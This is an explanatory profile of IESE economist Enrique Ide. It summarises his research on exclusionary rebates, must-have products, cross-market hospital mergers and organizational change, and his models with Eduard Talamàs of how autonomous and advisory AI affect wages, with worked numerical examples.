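# Enrique Ide: economist of organizations and AI at IESE Business School

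## Who is Enrique Ide, and what did he study before AI?

Enrique Ide is an economic theorist at IESE Business School in Barcelona. He works on industrial organization, the study of how firms compete and shut each other out of markets, and on organizational economics, which deals with incentives inside firms. Since 2023 he has also published mathematical models of how AI affects wages and the way firms divide up work.

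Ide, whose full name is Enrique Eduardo Ide Carvallo, earned a BA and an MA in economics at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. He then did his doctorate at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, finishing in 2020 under the economist Andrzej Skrzypacz, with Edward Lazear and Michael Ostrovsky as the other readers. IESE (2020) announced his arrival that September. His IESE staff profile, *Enrique Ide*, still listed him as an assistant professor in July 2026.

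Ide's dissertation, *Essays in microeconomics* (2020), gives a good overview of his early work. In it, he studied how established firms cope with new technologies, changing tastes and new rivals. In one chapter, he took change as inevitable and examined the conflicts inside a firm that make it respond badly. In the other two, he asked whether the firm can slow change by keeping more efficient competitors out.

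### Rebates and exclusive contracts

Four years before the doctorate, Ide had already published with Juan-Pablo Montero and Nicolás Figueroa on how firms keep competitors out. The background is an old dispute in competition policy. Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a dominant supplier cannot profitably pay shops to refuse a cheaper rival, because the shops would lose more than the supplier gains. Later "post-Chicago" models found that exclusive contracts can keep out an efficient entrant when nobody knows its costs in advance, when it needs a large scale to survive, or when the shops compete fiercely with one another.

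Competition authorities suspected that some discounts work the same way. In the *Michelin II* case, Michelin gave French truck-tyre dealers a rebate once their purchases passed a threshold. The rebate applied to every tyre, including those below the threshold. A dealer has to stock some Michelin tyres. If he buys the rest from a rival, he loses the discount even on the tyres he had to buy from Michelin.

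In *Discounts as a Barrier to Entry* (2016), Ide, Montero and Figueroa concluded that such rebates cannot shut out a more efficient entrant, even in the three settings where exclusive contracts can. An invented example shows why. A dealer resells 100 tyres at 10 each and must buy 40 of them from the incumbent. Each tyre costs the incumbent 5 to make and the entrant 4. If the entrant wins the other 60 sales, the incumbent can still charge 10 for each of its 40 tyres and earn 200. To win those 60 sales, the entrant could cut its price to cost, which would be worth 360 to the dealer. To keep the entrant out, the incumbent would have to give the dealer 360 in rebates. It would make 500 on all 100 tyres before rebates and keep 140, less than the 200 it would earn by letting the entrant in.

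Suppose instead that the dealer signed an exclusive contract before the entrant arrived, promising to pay the incumbent 300 if he buys elsewhere. The entrant's best offer is then worth only 60 to him, so the incumbent can keep him cheaply. In the model with large scale, a dealer signs because he expects the other dealers to sign, which would leave the entrant too small to survive whatever he does. Under a rebate, a dealer who buys elsewhere loses the discount but owes the incumbent nothing.

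Vergara (2023), in *Essays in Industrial Organization*, found a weak point in the result by adding a second period. The 40 tyres that only the incumbent can supply may reflect brand loyalty, or an entrant that has not yet built enough capacity, and either advantage can fade once the entrant is in the market. The incumbent then has future profits to defend. If dealers compete so hard that they earn nothing after entry, the incumbent need not compensate them for any future gains they give up, and it can spend its own future profits on resisting entry now. Rebates can then delay or prevent entry, provided the entrant's cost advantage is not too large. Vergara confirmed the original result in the settings with unknown costs, or with large scale and no competition between dealers. But hard competition between dealers is not unusual, so the 2016 finding is a weaker defence of rebates than it looks.

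### Products that shops cannot do without

Lawyers have repeatedly argued in court that a dealer must stock certain products, which they call "must-haves", usually without defining the term. The cable company Cablevision accused Viacom of forcing it to take unpopular channels along with popular ones such as Nickelodeon. Plaintiffs have made similar claims about Scotch tape and a Californian hospital chain. In *Monopolization with Must-Haves*, Ide and Montero (2024) defined a must-have as a product that a distributor cannot do without if its competitors carry it.

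Their model has one large supplier, two identical shops and two products. Only the supplier makes product A. Many equally efficient producers make product B and sell it at cost. Consumers want both products but visit only one shop.

If the supplier sold only B, he could not charge shops more than rival suppliers do, because competition between the shops pushes B's retail price down to cost and a shop that paid more for its supplies could not match its neighbour. But consumers usually value A at more than its price, which gives them a reason to prefer shops that stock it. The supplier can therefore offer A only to shops that agree to buy B exclusively from him, and charge them more for B. Each shop accepts because it would otherwise lose its customers to other shops. Consumers end up paying more for B, which many firms were ready to supply cheaply.

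The leverage comes from what consumers gain from buying A. A monopolist who can already charge consumers nearly all that A is worth to them therefore has little to threaten the shops with, and does better to take his profit on A directly. The mechanism also needs shops that compete and consumers who do all their shopping in one place. If either condition fails, the supplier can earn no more than the ordinary monopoly profit on A, as the Chicago economists had argued.

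Ide and Montero found that the obvious remedy, a ban on tying (selling A only together with B), may achieve nothing. When shops compete intensely, the supplier can deal with only one of them and get almost the same outcome. When shops compete less intensely, because consumers have favourites, a ban can leave consumers as a whole worse off than under tying, since the supplier's refusal to deal with some shops drives some people away from the shop they prefer. The only intervention in the model that leaves every consumer better off in all circumstances combines a ban on tying or on exclusivity with a duty to deal with every shop on equal terms. Ide and Montero concede that an antitrust agency would need the information and powers of a regulator to enforce it.

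The model shows that the plaintiffs' story is internally consistent, but a model of this kind does not provide evidence of whether Viacom or anyone else did this.

### A merger of two hospitals, in numbers

Ide also considered shopping habits when studying mergers between hospitals in different towns or different specialties. American competition authorities have mostly allowed these mergers, reasoning that patients cannot substitute one hospital for the other. Yet several empirical studies have found that insurers pay more afterwards, with no matching gain in quality.

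There were two conflicting explanations of how insurers see such hospitals. In one, an employer choosing a health plan will tolerate one missing hospital but not two, so the hospitals are substitutes for the insurer and a merger raises prices. In the other, employers want plans that cover everything, so the hospitals are complements, each making the other more valuable, and a merger should lower prices. Ide (2024), in *Cross-Market Mergers with Common Customers*, showed that both explanations can be right about employers, and that whether the hospitals are substitutes or complements for the insurer depends on where it makes its money.

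The following example applies his formula to invented numbers. The insurer's profit before it pays the hospitals is the number of employers who buy the plan times the margin it earns on each. Of 100 employers, 40 buy the plan whether or not it includes hospitals C and D, 50 buy it only if it includes at least one of them, and 10 buy it only if it includes both. The insurer earns 12 per employer on the full plan. In case one, 10 of that comes from the rest of the network and 1 from each of the two hospitals. In case two, 2 comes from the rest of the network and 5 from each hospital.

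| Plan | Employers who buy | Profit, case one | Profit, case two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes C and D | 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Lacks one of them | 90 | 990 | 630 |
| Lacks both | 40 | 400 | 80 |

Suppose each hospital negotiates a lump-sum fee equal to half of what the insurer would lose without that hospital. In case one, losing a single hospital would cost the insurer 210, so each hospital gets 105 and the two get 210 in total. After a merger, they can threaten to leave together, which would cost the insurer 800, so their joint fee rises to 400.

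In case two, losing one hospital costs 570, so each hospital gets half of that, 285, for a total of 570. Losing both costs 1,120, so the merged pair gets 560. The merger slightly lowers the bill, from 570 to 560, although the employers behave exactly as before.

In case one, the insurer values the hospitals mainly because they attract employers, on whom it then earns money elsewhere. Either hospital alone would attract most of them, so the two are close substitutes. In case two, the money comes from the hospitals themselves, and each one increases the number of employers on whom the other earns its 5.

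Ide drew a quick test from this. If the plan contains only the merging hospitals, or if losing both drives away no more customers than the two separate losses added together, the hospitals must be complements for the insurer, and the merger can't raise prices in this way. The example fails the test because losing both hospitals drives away 60 customers, more than the 20 from the two separate losses. A merger that fails the test still needs a closer look, as case two shows.

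He also advised that when an authority wants two merging groups with several products each to sell some off, it should pick the products that attract customers. Picking the ones that earn the margin would remove what was holding prices down. Applying any of this requires estimating how many customers would leave, which is hard, though the US government's case against AT&T used such figures. The lump sums are also a simplification, because they only move money between firms. In the fuller version of the model, the parties negotiate a price per unit, which affects consumers.

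### Why successful organizations change badly

Ide's job market paper, from the winter of 2019–20, was about the dissertation's other theme, change inside the firm. According to the abstract on Ide's Stanford page, *Enrique Ide*, a manager decides when to reorganize and an employee carries it out, with the hard work at the start and the results later. Both know the same facts, but nobody can verify the employee's effort, so a contract cannot specify it. The manager also cannot commit in advance to a policy on when to reorganize.

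In the model, the firm gives new reorganizations less time to work than it ideally should, but it also keeps the status quo too long when past reorganizations have led to a profitable business. This would explain why people complain both that companies reorganize constantly and that they never change.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in a closely related article, *Dual Moral Hazard and the Tyranny of Success* (Ide, 2024). In it, an organization chooses between a safe business with a known return and a risky one it can learn about only by trying it. An employee must first set up the risky business, and because no contract can cover that work, his pay has to depend on the business succeeding. But the manager has less reason to wait for a success she must share, so she gives up early. The employee expects this and needs a larger reward to make the effort worthwhile, which makes her even less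 patient. A more profitable safe business makes giving up more tempting, and the damage can be large enough to leave the organization worse off overall.

In *How to escape the success trap* (2021), a short article for managers, Ide argued that successful firms can fail even when they are perfectly alert to threats, although the popular explanation is complacency. He argued that too much alertness can also be harmful, because employees whose managers chase every new technology will expect the current project to lose out to the next one. He recommended that managers commit to a new direction and make sure employees believe it. Where trust is lacking, he suggested a separate division with its own budget.

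His example is BioNTech, the company behind the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Its founder, Ugur Sahin, had earlier tried to work with large drug companies, but their managers kept stopping the collaborations after two or three years. This is thin evidence. It is one founder's recollection, and it fits the warning about restless managers better than the theory about success, because the profitability of the partners' existing business plays no part in it.

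The working paper "Double-sided moral hazard and the innovator's dilemma", listed under 2021 in a copied profile, Coursalytics' *Enrique Ide*, is almost certainly the 2024 article under an earlier title. "Double-sided" and "dual" moral hazard both mean that each of two parties may fail to do its part because no contract can compel it, and the "innovator's dilemma" is the business writer Clayton Christensen's name for the failure of successful firms to innovate. IESE's updated version of the 2021 article for managers also links the words "my research" to the 2024 paper. The job-market paper is less closely related. It has the same elements, but its model follows a series of reorganizations, while the published one concerns a choice between an old business and a new one.

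### Eduard Talamàs and the turn to AI

Eduard Talamàs, Ide's co-author on AI, came to IESE a year before him. He studied economics at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona and took his doctorate at Harvard. When IESE (2019) announced his appointment, he was working on bargaining and investment in economic networks. According to the speaker's biography in Luohan Academy's webinar notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Benjamin Golub supervised his thesis, and he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. Both men came to AI as theorists of contracts, bargaining and organizations, with no background in computer science or in the measurement of labor markets.

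Ide turned to AI in December 2023, when he and a coauthor posted *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), on how firms reorganize when computing power can do the work of people. IESE (2026) reported that the school's alumni association named it the best article of 2025. *The Turing Valley* (2024), posted the following August, is about AI that is better than people at some things and worse at others. Ide has since written alone about how young workers acquire know-how once AI takes over the tasks they used to learn on.

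| Date | Work | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Discounts as a Barrier to Entry* | Montero, Figueroa | Rebates and the exclusion of rivals |
| 2020 | *Essays in microeconomics* | none | Doctoral dissertation |
| December 2023 (first posted) | *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* | Talamàs | AI and the organization of firms |
| February 2024 (draft) | *Cross-Market Mergers with Common Customers* | none | Mergers of suppliers in separate markets |
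| August 2024 | *Monopolization with Must-Haves* | Montero | Tying and exclusivity |
| August 2024 (first posted) | *The Turing Valley* | Talamàs | AI capabilities and labor income |
| Late 2024 | *Dual Moral Hazard and the Tyranny of Success* | none | Why success hampers innovation |

### Three ideas behind the AI models

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by experience and cannot write down as rules. A mechanic may hear that something is wrong with an engine and know what to do, yet be unable to list the steps in her reasoning. Ordinary software can take over only tasks that somebody can spell out, so work that relies on tacit knowledge was long protected from automation. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* starts from the premise that AI removes this protection.

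A competitive equilibrium is a set of wages, prices and jobs at which no firm or person gains by changing their choice. If garages pay less than a mechanic brings in, some garage will profit by offering a little more, and the bidding goes on until there is nothing left to gain. Everyone in a competitive equilibrium takes prices as given, whereas Ide's earlier papers were about how the tyre maker and the owner of product A used their power to influence prices.

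The marginal product of labor is the extra output from adding one more person. If four mechanics repair 40 cars a week and five repair 46, the marginal product of labor is six repairs, even though the five average more than nine each. In a competitive equilibrium, the wage equals the value of those six repairs, because at a higher wage a garage would gain by letting someone go, and at a lower one another garage would gain by hiring.

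Output and wages can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose new equipment lets four mechanics repair 60 cars a week and five repair 63. The garage with five mechanics now repairs 17 more cars a week than before, but the wage has fallen from the value of six repairs to the value of three.

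## Who gains and who loses when firms can use AI agents?

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in December 2025, Ide and Talamàs found that who gains and who loses depends largely on whether AI can work by itself. Autonomous AI, which can do production work as well as give advice, mainly benefits the people who know the most. Non-autonomous AI, or a co-pilot, can only advise a human who does the work, so the people who know the least are its main beneficiaries. Total output is higher with autonomous AI.

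### The knowledge hierarchy

The article builds on a model that Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, introduced in 2000. In this model, firms exist to save experts' time. Much of what experts know is tacit, so other people have to ask them for it. In a knowledge hierarchy, other people do the routine work and take only the problems they cannot solve to the experts.

Each person has knowledge z, a number between 0 and 1. Each job brings a problem whose difficulty is drawn at random from the same range. A person solves the problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so z is the share of problems she can solve alone. A solved problem produces one unit of output, and an unsolved one produces nothing.

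A worker who gets stuck on a problem can ask a solver. Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker who can solve a share z of her problems gets stuck on the remaining 1−z, so she uses h(1−z) of the solver's time, and one solver can support n(z) = 1/(h(1−z)) workers. If h is one half, a solver can support two workers who can solve none of their problems, four who can solve half, or 20 who can solve 90%.

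The most knowledgeable people become solvers, because they can apply what they know to many problems instead of one. The best solvers also get the best workers. Better workers ask for help less often, which allows a larger team, and a solver's knowledge is worth more in a larger team. If knowledge is evenly spread across the population and h is one half, everyone with knowledge below about 0.76 is a worker and everyone above is a solver.

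### What AI agents change

Ide and Talamàs then added AI agents. All agents have the same knowledge, since any computer can run a copy of the best model. Each agent needs one unit of compute, which gives it the working time of one person. Compute is abundant relative to human time, so there are more agents than people can work with, and some agents work alone. An agent working alone solves a share of problems equal to its knowledge, and competition sets the rent for a unit of compute at that amount.

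A person who has exactly as much knowledge as autonomous AI therefore earns what an agent costs. This always lowers her pay, because before AI she earned more in a team than she could have produced alone. With the numbers above, someone with knowledge of 0.85 earns 1.00 before AI and 0.85 once AI has the same knowledge.

The effect on other people depends on whose job the AI could do. IESE Business School's *Cómo entender el impacto potencial de la IA en el trabajo* (2024), a Spanish summary for managers, uses a law firm as an example. Basic AI, which is as good as an average associate, has the same effect as a large influx of new associates. Associates' pay falls, demand for partners rises, and the best associates move from routine work to problem-solving as partners. Advanced AI, which knows as much as a partner, moves people the other way. It makes expert help cheap, so firms want more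 people to do routine work, and the weakest partners go back to it.

Basic AI also changes who helps whom. AI agents become the best workers available, so the best solvers supervise them, and the remaining human workers have to get help from less knowledgeable solvers. Beane and Anthony (2024) observed something similar in investment banks, where junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners, although Ide and Talamàs call this kind of evidence anecdotal.

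### Wages in a worked example

The table gives wages calculated from the article's formulas, assuming that knowledge is evenly spread and h equals one half. The knowledge level is 0.425 for basic AI and 0.85 for advanced AI.

| | Wage of the least knowledgeable person (z = 0) | Wage of the most knowledgeable person (z = 1) | Average wage | Share of people whose wage falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 | – |
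| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 61% |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.425 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 31% |
| Basic, advice only | 0.425 | 1.56 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 | 20% |

Before AI, the most knowledgeable person supervises about 8.5 workers with knowledge of 0.76. Each produces 1 with her help and is paid 0.81, which leaves her 0.19 per worker, or 1.58 in all. When basic AI arrives, she supervises only 3.5 agents, because they get stuck more often than the workers did. But each agent rents for 0.425, which leaves her 0.575 per agent, or 2.00 in all. With a better AI, she would earn less per agent but supervise more agents. The two effects cancel exactly, so she earns 2.00 with any autonomous AI that knows less than she does.

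The least knowledgeable person cannot solve anything alone. Before AI, she and one colleague share a solver with knowledge of 0.76. The two workers produce 1.53, of which the solver takes 0.81 and each worker gets 0.36. Once basic AI has drawn the better solvers away, their solver has knowledge of only 0.53 and the two workers produce 1.07. The solver now earns no more than by working alone, so the workers' combined share of output rises from 47% to 50%. Each worker still gets less than before, 0.27, because output has fallen much more than their share has risen.

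With advanced AI, the same person can ask an agent for help. An agent working alone solves 85% of problems and uses a whole unit of compute. If she does the job and asks the agent each time, they also solve 85% but use only half a unit. A unit of compute rents for 0.85, so she saves 0.425, and competing firms pay her that amount. In this example, the least knowledgeable person gains from autonomous AI once its knowledge exceeds about 0.71, a little below the level of a pre-AI solver.

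The losers from advanced autonomous AI are people with knowledge between roughly 0.63 and 0.95, including many of the former experts and the workers just below them. Ide and Talamàs proved that any winners from autonomous AI are always at the two ends of the knowledge scale.

### When AI can only advise

If AI cannot do the work itself, it can only advise humans. Compute is abundant, so some of it stands idle and its rent falls to zero. The least knowledgeable person then gets advice free and keeps everything she produces, which is 0.85 with the advanced AI. She also no longer competes with AI for routine work. The most knowledgeable person competes with free AI advice and has no cheap AI agents to supervise, so she always earns less than she would with autonomous AI. In this example she also earns less than she did before AI, though with other numbers she can earn more.

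In the last row of the table, everyone with knowledge below about 0.73 asks the AI for help and earns 0.85, so a person who could solve 70% of problems alone earns the same as one who could solve none. People a little below the AI's level still ask other humans, because workers in the model can pass a problem on only once, and an AI with barely more knowledge than a worker could seldom solve a problem that she couldn't.

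This result depends on what "non-autonomous" means. The abstract of the April 2024 draft of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* did not distinguish AI by autonomy. In November 2024, IESE Business School told managers that non-autonomous AI would at first favor the most capable people, because they could best help the AI when it got stuck. By December, the article had defined non-autonomous AI as a co-pilot that only gives advice. The published result, that non-autonomous AI favors the least knowledgeable people, applies when a human asks the machine for help. A machine that does most of the work and needs human help is a different case, and many workplaces that require human sign-off may be closer to it.

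### Two studies that seem to disagree

Ide and Talamàs used the distinction to reconcile two groups of empirical studies. Their main example from the first group is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, which suggested replies while the staff handled the conversations. Less skilled staff became significantly more productive, while the productivity of experienced staff hardly changed. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, gave the sample as 5,179 support agents and listed several similar results. In one, consultants with below-median performance improved by 43% when they used GPT-4.

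Berger and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite. They used frequently updated data on job postings from the company LinkUp. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, postings for white-collar jobs that require little knowledge, such as entry-level office work, fell markedly, while postings for high-knowledge jobs, such as executive positions, rose.

The proposed explanation is that the support staff had a co-pilot, whereas the firms in the job-postings data treated AI as a basic co-worker that could replace junior people. This is plausible, but neither study tests it. One measured productivity inside a single firm and the other measured demand for labor across many, and a tool can make novices more productive while their employer hires fewer of them. Other things also changed in the labor market after November 2022. The main difficulty is that ChatGPT appears on both sides.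 It was released as a chat assistant, and one of the experiments on Garicano's list, in which the less skilled gained most, used it. If the same product counts as a co-pilot in one study and a co-worker in another, the label describes how firms use the product, and that use has to be measured separately.

Talamàs seems to agree. In slides for a November 2025 talk at the Bank of Spain, also titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, he wrote only that the two groups of studies "arguably" concern different kinds of AI, and he called on researchers to measure a system's "action quotient" as well as its intelligence. After a conference in June 2026, he still thought it was too early to say how AI was affecting the labor market, according to IESE Insight's *Is AI already transforming the economy?*

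### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of the simplifications matter little. Ide and Talamàs allowed only two layers in a firm, but they showed in an appendix that the conditions under which the least and the most knowledgeable gain hold for any number of layers. They also assumed a single AI model. If there are several and all need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the best one. Firms use weaker models only if they are much cheaper to run.

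The results depend more on other assumptions. The most knowledgeable people are sure to gain from autonomous AI only if helping with a problem takes fairly little time. In the example, this time, h, must be below three quarters, and above that level AI can sometimes harm them. They must also know more than the AI. Once AI can solve every problem that the best human can, her time is worth no more than an agent's, and her wage drops from 2 to 1, well below the 1.58 she earned before AI. The drop is sudden because, as long as the AI fails at any problem, she can sell her small advantage to an enormous number of agents. Real labor markets seem unlikely to behave so abruptly. The model also ranks all knowledge on one scale, so it leaves out AI with uneven abilities, which Ide and Talamàs studied in *The Turing Valley*.

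The assumption that matters most for ordinary workers is that there is always more work than people and AI agents together can do, which rules out unemployment. When Ide and Talamàs dropped this assumption in an extension, everyone who knew less than the autonomous AI lost their job, and only people who knew more kept working, on the problems it could not solve. With the advanced AI in the example, 85% of people would be out of work, including the least knowledgeable, who gained in the main model.

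Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argued that entrepreneurs can prevent this by creating more work for AI, if doing so is cheap enough. It requires turning a messy need into a clear task, supplying the right data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. If that costs less than the value of what AI produces on the task, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again. Compute then earns a rent equal to the difference, and human time is worth something because it saves compute. If the cost is higher, the supply of tasks stalls and people who know less than the AI lose their jobs.

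This addition is useful because it identifies something that governments and firms can influence, such as liability rules and access to data. But it only guarantees that wages stay above zero. If AI solves 85% of problems and setting up a task costs 0.80, compute rents for 0.05, and a person who saves half a unit of compute earns only 0.025.

Garicano also argued that once compute is cheap, who gets paid depends on how autonomous AI is. If every task still needs a human, nobody becomes redundant even with unlimited compute, and wages move closer together. His example is radiology, where demand for radiologists and their wages were at record highs by 2025, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and some models were beating them on benchmarks by 2017. Garicano attributed these highs to varied real-world conditions and legal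 liability, which keep a person involved in each case.

### Should governments limit AI's autonomy?

Ide and Talamàs described a choice between output and equality. Limiting AI to advice reduces wage inequality, but it also leaves compute idle, which lowers output. They did not estimate the size of either effect.

In the worked example, the average wage with advanced AI is 0.71 if the AI is autonomous and 0.87 if it can only advise. If there is enough compute for three agents per person, total output per person is 3.26 with autonomy and 0.87 without. Autonomy therefore produces almost four times as much, but 2.55 of the 3.26 goes to the owners of the compute, and people who live on their wages are worse off on average. Autonomy could leave everyone better off if the owners paid tax on that income, or if everybody held a share of the compute. The case for limiting autonomy is weaker with basic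 AI, because the average wage is higher with autonomy (0.76) than without it (0.70).

These figures probably understate the cost of a limit, because the model assumes a fixed amount of compute. Under a strict limit, compute earns nothing, so nobody would build data centers.

A country may also be unable to impose such a limit alone. The paper that other authors cite as "Ide and Talamàs (2026)" addresses this problem. It is almost certainly *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, a 2025 discussion paper that IESE Business School lists as a 2026 publication in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*. The paper puts the knowledge hierarchy into a world with two regions. Before AI, the advanced economy specializes in solving problems and the emerging economy in routine knowledge work that foreign firms send there.

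Talamàs summarized the results in another talk called *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, in Vienna in May 2025. Advanced AI increases offshoring, while basic AI reduces it, presumably because agents take over the routine work that firms used to send abroad. As in the earlier article, a worldwide limit on autonomy reduces wage inequality and output. But only countries that host the compute can meaningfully regulate autonomy, and most of it is in advanced economies, above all the United States. According to *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025), a ban on autonomous AI in the emerging economy alone would do little for its lower-skilled workers and would harm its most knowledgeable people.

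## Does AI with fewer weak spots lower wages?

In the current version of *The Turing Valley*, AI with fewer weak spots can lower or raise wages, depending on which problems it learns to solve. Wages fall if people were already solving most of those problems, but can rise if most are problems that nobody could solve before.

Unlike Ide and Talamàs's earlier model, this one is about jagged AI, which is better than humans in some areas of knowledge and worse in others. In its basic form everyone has the same knowledge, so the question changes from which people gain to whether people as a whole earn more when AI improves. AI developers are trying to remove the weak spots, and some leading economists worry that this will make AI a closer substitute for people.

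### How the claim changed

The first version, from August 2024, gave a simpler answer. Labor income falls when AI improves in areas where it is weaker than people, and rises when AI improves in areas where it is stronger. A graph of labor income against AI's knowledge therefore has a valley around the point where AI matches people. The title refers to this valley and to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a human. If AI began behind people in everything and improved gradually, it would first lower labor income and might raise it only later. Ide and Talamàs suggested temporary income support while labor income falls, or a rule that developers may deploy a new model only if it is much better than the last.

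They also found that, unless people are weak in every dimension, the best AI for labor is as bad as possible where people are relatively strong and as good as possible where they are relatively weak. Such an AI is cheap to rent because it can do little alone, and people can supply what it lacks. The owners of compute would prefer an AI that is good at everything. If two groups of people know different things, they may also disagree with each other about which AI they want.

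All this assumed that a human and an AI can combine their partial knowledge perfectly. By July 2026, the abstract of *The Turing Valley* for a conference in Fontainebleau had made the claim conditional. Progress in AI's weak dimension can raise labor income if people and AI can pass each other only complete solutions and AI is far enough ahead in its strong dimension. A rewritten version followed at the end of that month. Its acknowledgments include an editor, the economist Pascual Restrepo, and two referees, but the paper names no journal, and there is no sign yet that one has accepted it.

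### What a referral is worth

In the model, solving a problem requires enough knowledge in each of two dimensions. Treating a patient, for example, takes a correct diagnosis and a clear conversation. AI is stronger in one dimension and humans in the other. AI tries every problem first and refers those it can't solve to a human.

Suppose AI solves 40% of problems alone and a human can solve a third of the remaining 60%. If each referral takes a tenth of her time, she can handle ten, which is about how many 16.7 agents send her. With her help, each agent solves 60% of its problems instead of 40%. Compute is abundant, so an agent rents for the 0.40 it could produce alone, which leaves the firm 0.20 per agent, or 3.33 in total. Competition between firms raises her wage to the full 3.33.

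The same 3.33 is ten referrals times one third. In general, the wage is the number of referrals a person can handle multiplied by the chance that she succeeds given that AI has failed:

wage per referral = (share solved with human help − share AI solves alone) ÷ share AI fails to solve

The share of problems that need a human does not by itself change her wage. If AI failed at only 1% of problems and she could solve a third of those, she would still earn 3.33, with her ten referrals coming from 1,000 agents.

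The doctor's value has two sources. The first is screening. AI handles the problems it can solve, so she spends her time only on those it has failed to solve. The second is knowledge integration, which lets her and AI solve problems that neither could solve alone. For example, AI may supply a diagnosis she would have missed, and she explains it to a patient AI could not have reached.

### Why it matters whether knowledge combines

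Invented numbers for the medical case show how the two sources differ. AI can diagnose 90% of patients and talk successfully with 20%. The doctor can diagnose 50% and talk successfully with 80%. AI can make every diagnosis she can, she can handle every conversation AI can, and how hard a patient is to diagnose is unrelated to how hard that patient is to talk to.

AI then treats 18% of patients alone (90% of 20%). If knowledge combines perfectly, AI and the doctor together treat 72% (90% of 80%). Out of 100 patients, AI fails with 82 and the doctor treats 54 of them, so she earns 0.66 per referral. If AI learns to talk to 50% of patients, it treats 45% alone, but the joint total stays at 72% because conversation did not limit the pair. The doctor now treats 27 of the 55 patients AI refers to her, and her wage per referral drops to 0.49.

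With perfect integration, this happens whenever AI improves in its weak dimension. Every patient AI newly treats alone is one it was already treating with the doctor, so the pool of referrals loses patients she can help and keeps all those she can't. Better diagnosis has the opposite effect because it adds patients whom nobody could treat before. If AI could diagnose everyone while still talking to only 20%, the doctor's wage per referral would rise from 0.66 to 0.75.

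Suppose instead that the doctor cannot use AI's diagnosis and has to treat referred patients by herself. Patients who have a disease that only AI recognizes and need a conversation that only she can manage then go untreated. As AI gets better at talking, it begins to treat some of them without her, and they stop taking up her time. It also takes over some patients she could have treated. Her wage rises if the share of AI's newly cured patients whom she could have treated is lower than her current success rate on referrals.

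In this example, she succeeds with 37% of referrals but could have treated 56% of the patients AI newly handles, so her wage per referral falls to 0.27. When AI goes first and the two difficulties are unrelated, no lead in diagnosis is large enough to reverse this. Her wage would rise only if the patients AI learned to talk to mostly had diseases she could not diagnose. Imperfect integration therefore allows wages to rise but doesn't make that likely.

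### A rise and a fall from almost the same progress

An appendix to the 2026 version of *The Turing Valley* has an example in which the wage can rise or fall when AI improves. At first, the human and AI can both solve 10% of problems, AI alone can solve another 30%, the human alone can solve another 20%, and neither can solve the remaining 40%. AI fails at 60% of problems and the human solves a third of those, so the wage per referral is one third. AI then learns to solve about half of the problems it could not solve before.

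| | AI solves alone | Only the human solves | Nobody solves | Wage per referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.33 |
| AI learns 52% of the unsolved problems and 48% of the human-only ones | 70.4% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 0.35 |
| AI learns 48% of the unsolved problems and 52% of the human-only ones | 69.6% | 9.6% | 20.8% | 0.32 |

In the second row, the human is needed for about half as many problems as before but earns more, because the referrals she can't solve have fallen slightly faster than the ones she can. In the third row, they have fallen slightly more slowly, so she earns less.

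People who discuss AI and work usually distinguish automation, in which AI takes over a problem that needed a human, from augmentation, in which humans with AI solve a problem that neither could solve before. In a third transition, AI alone solves a problem that nobody could solve before. This transition is easy to overlook because humans don't solve the problem before or after it, but it raises the wage because people no longer waste time on that problem. Both improvements in the table combine automation with this third transition and involve no augmentation.

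### What human-with-AI experiments measure

A natural measure of what people still contribute is the score of humans working with AI minus the score of AI alone. In the table, this gap falls from 20 points to 10.4 or 9.6. It roughly halves in both cases, although the wage rises in one and falls in the other. Dividing the gap by AI's failure rate gives the wage per referral, but even then, the gaps in the two cases differ by less than one point, which few experiments could detect.

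Merali (2025) made this kind of comparison across models of different strength in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, with each task taking about 26 minutes on average. Each person had access to one of 13 language models or to none. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. An acceptable answer earned $15, and a grade of 5 or more earned another $15. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, the graders also marked answers that the models had produced alone.

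On those tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with AI averaged 4.34. The grade of AI alone rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models averaged more than 6. But the grade of people with AI stayed near 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved the weakest models' work by well over half a point and made the strongest models' work worse, in some cases by more than a point and a half. The flat trend is an estimate from 167 answers, but its margin of error is small enough to rule out a rise as steep as the one for AI alone.

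If the gap measured the value of labor, the labor of people working with the best models would have negative value. Labor cannot have negative value in the referral model, because a human sees only problems on which AI has already failed and can at worst fail too. In the experiment, people worked on every task and controlled the final text, so they could make a good answer worse.

Merali suggested that people aim for a fixed standard and then stop. This is hard to believe as a full explanation, because a grade of 5 doubled their pay and their average was below that, while the strongest models' own answers averaged 5 or more. Many would have earned more by handing in the model's answer unchanged. Perhaps they could not tell how good it was, or got worse answers from the model than the experimenter did.

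The experiment therefore supports the warning about the gap, but it does not test the theory of wages. Testing the theory would require something like giving professionals only the AI answers that graders had marked below 5 and counting how many they could raise to 5. Such a test would also expose the model's heavy reliance on the assumption that somebody knows when AI has failed. If people have to check every answer to find the bad ones, much of the benefit of screening is lost.

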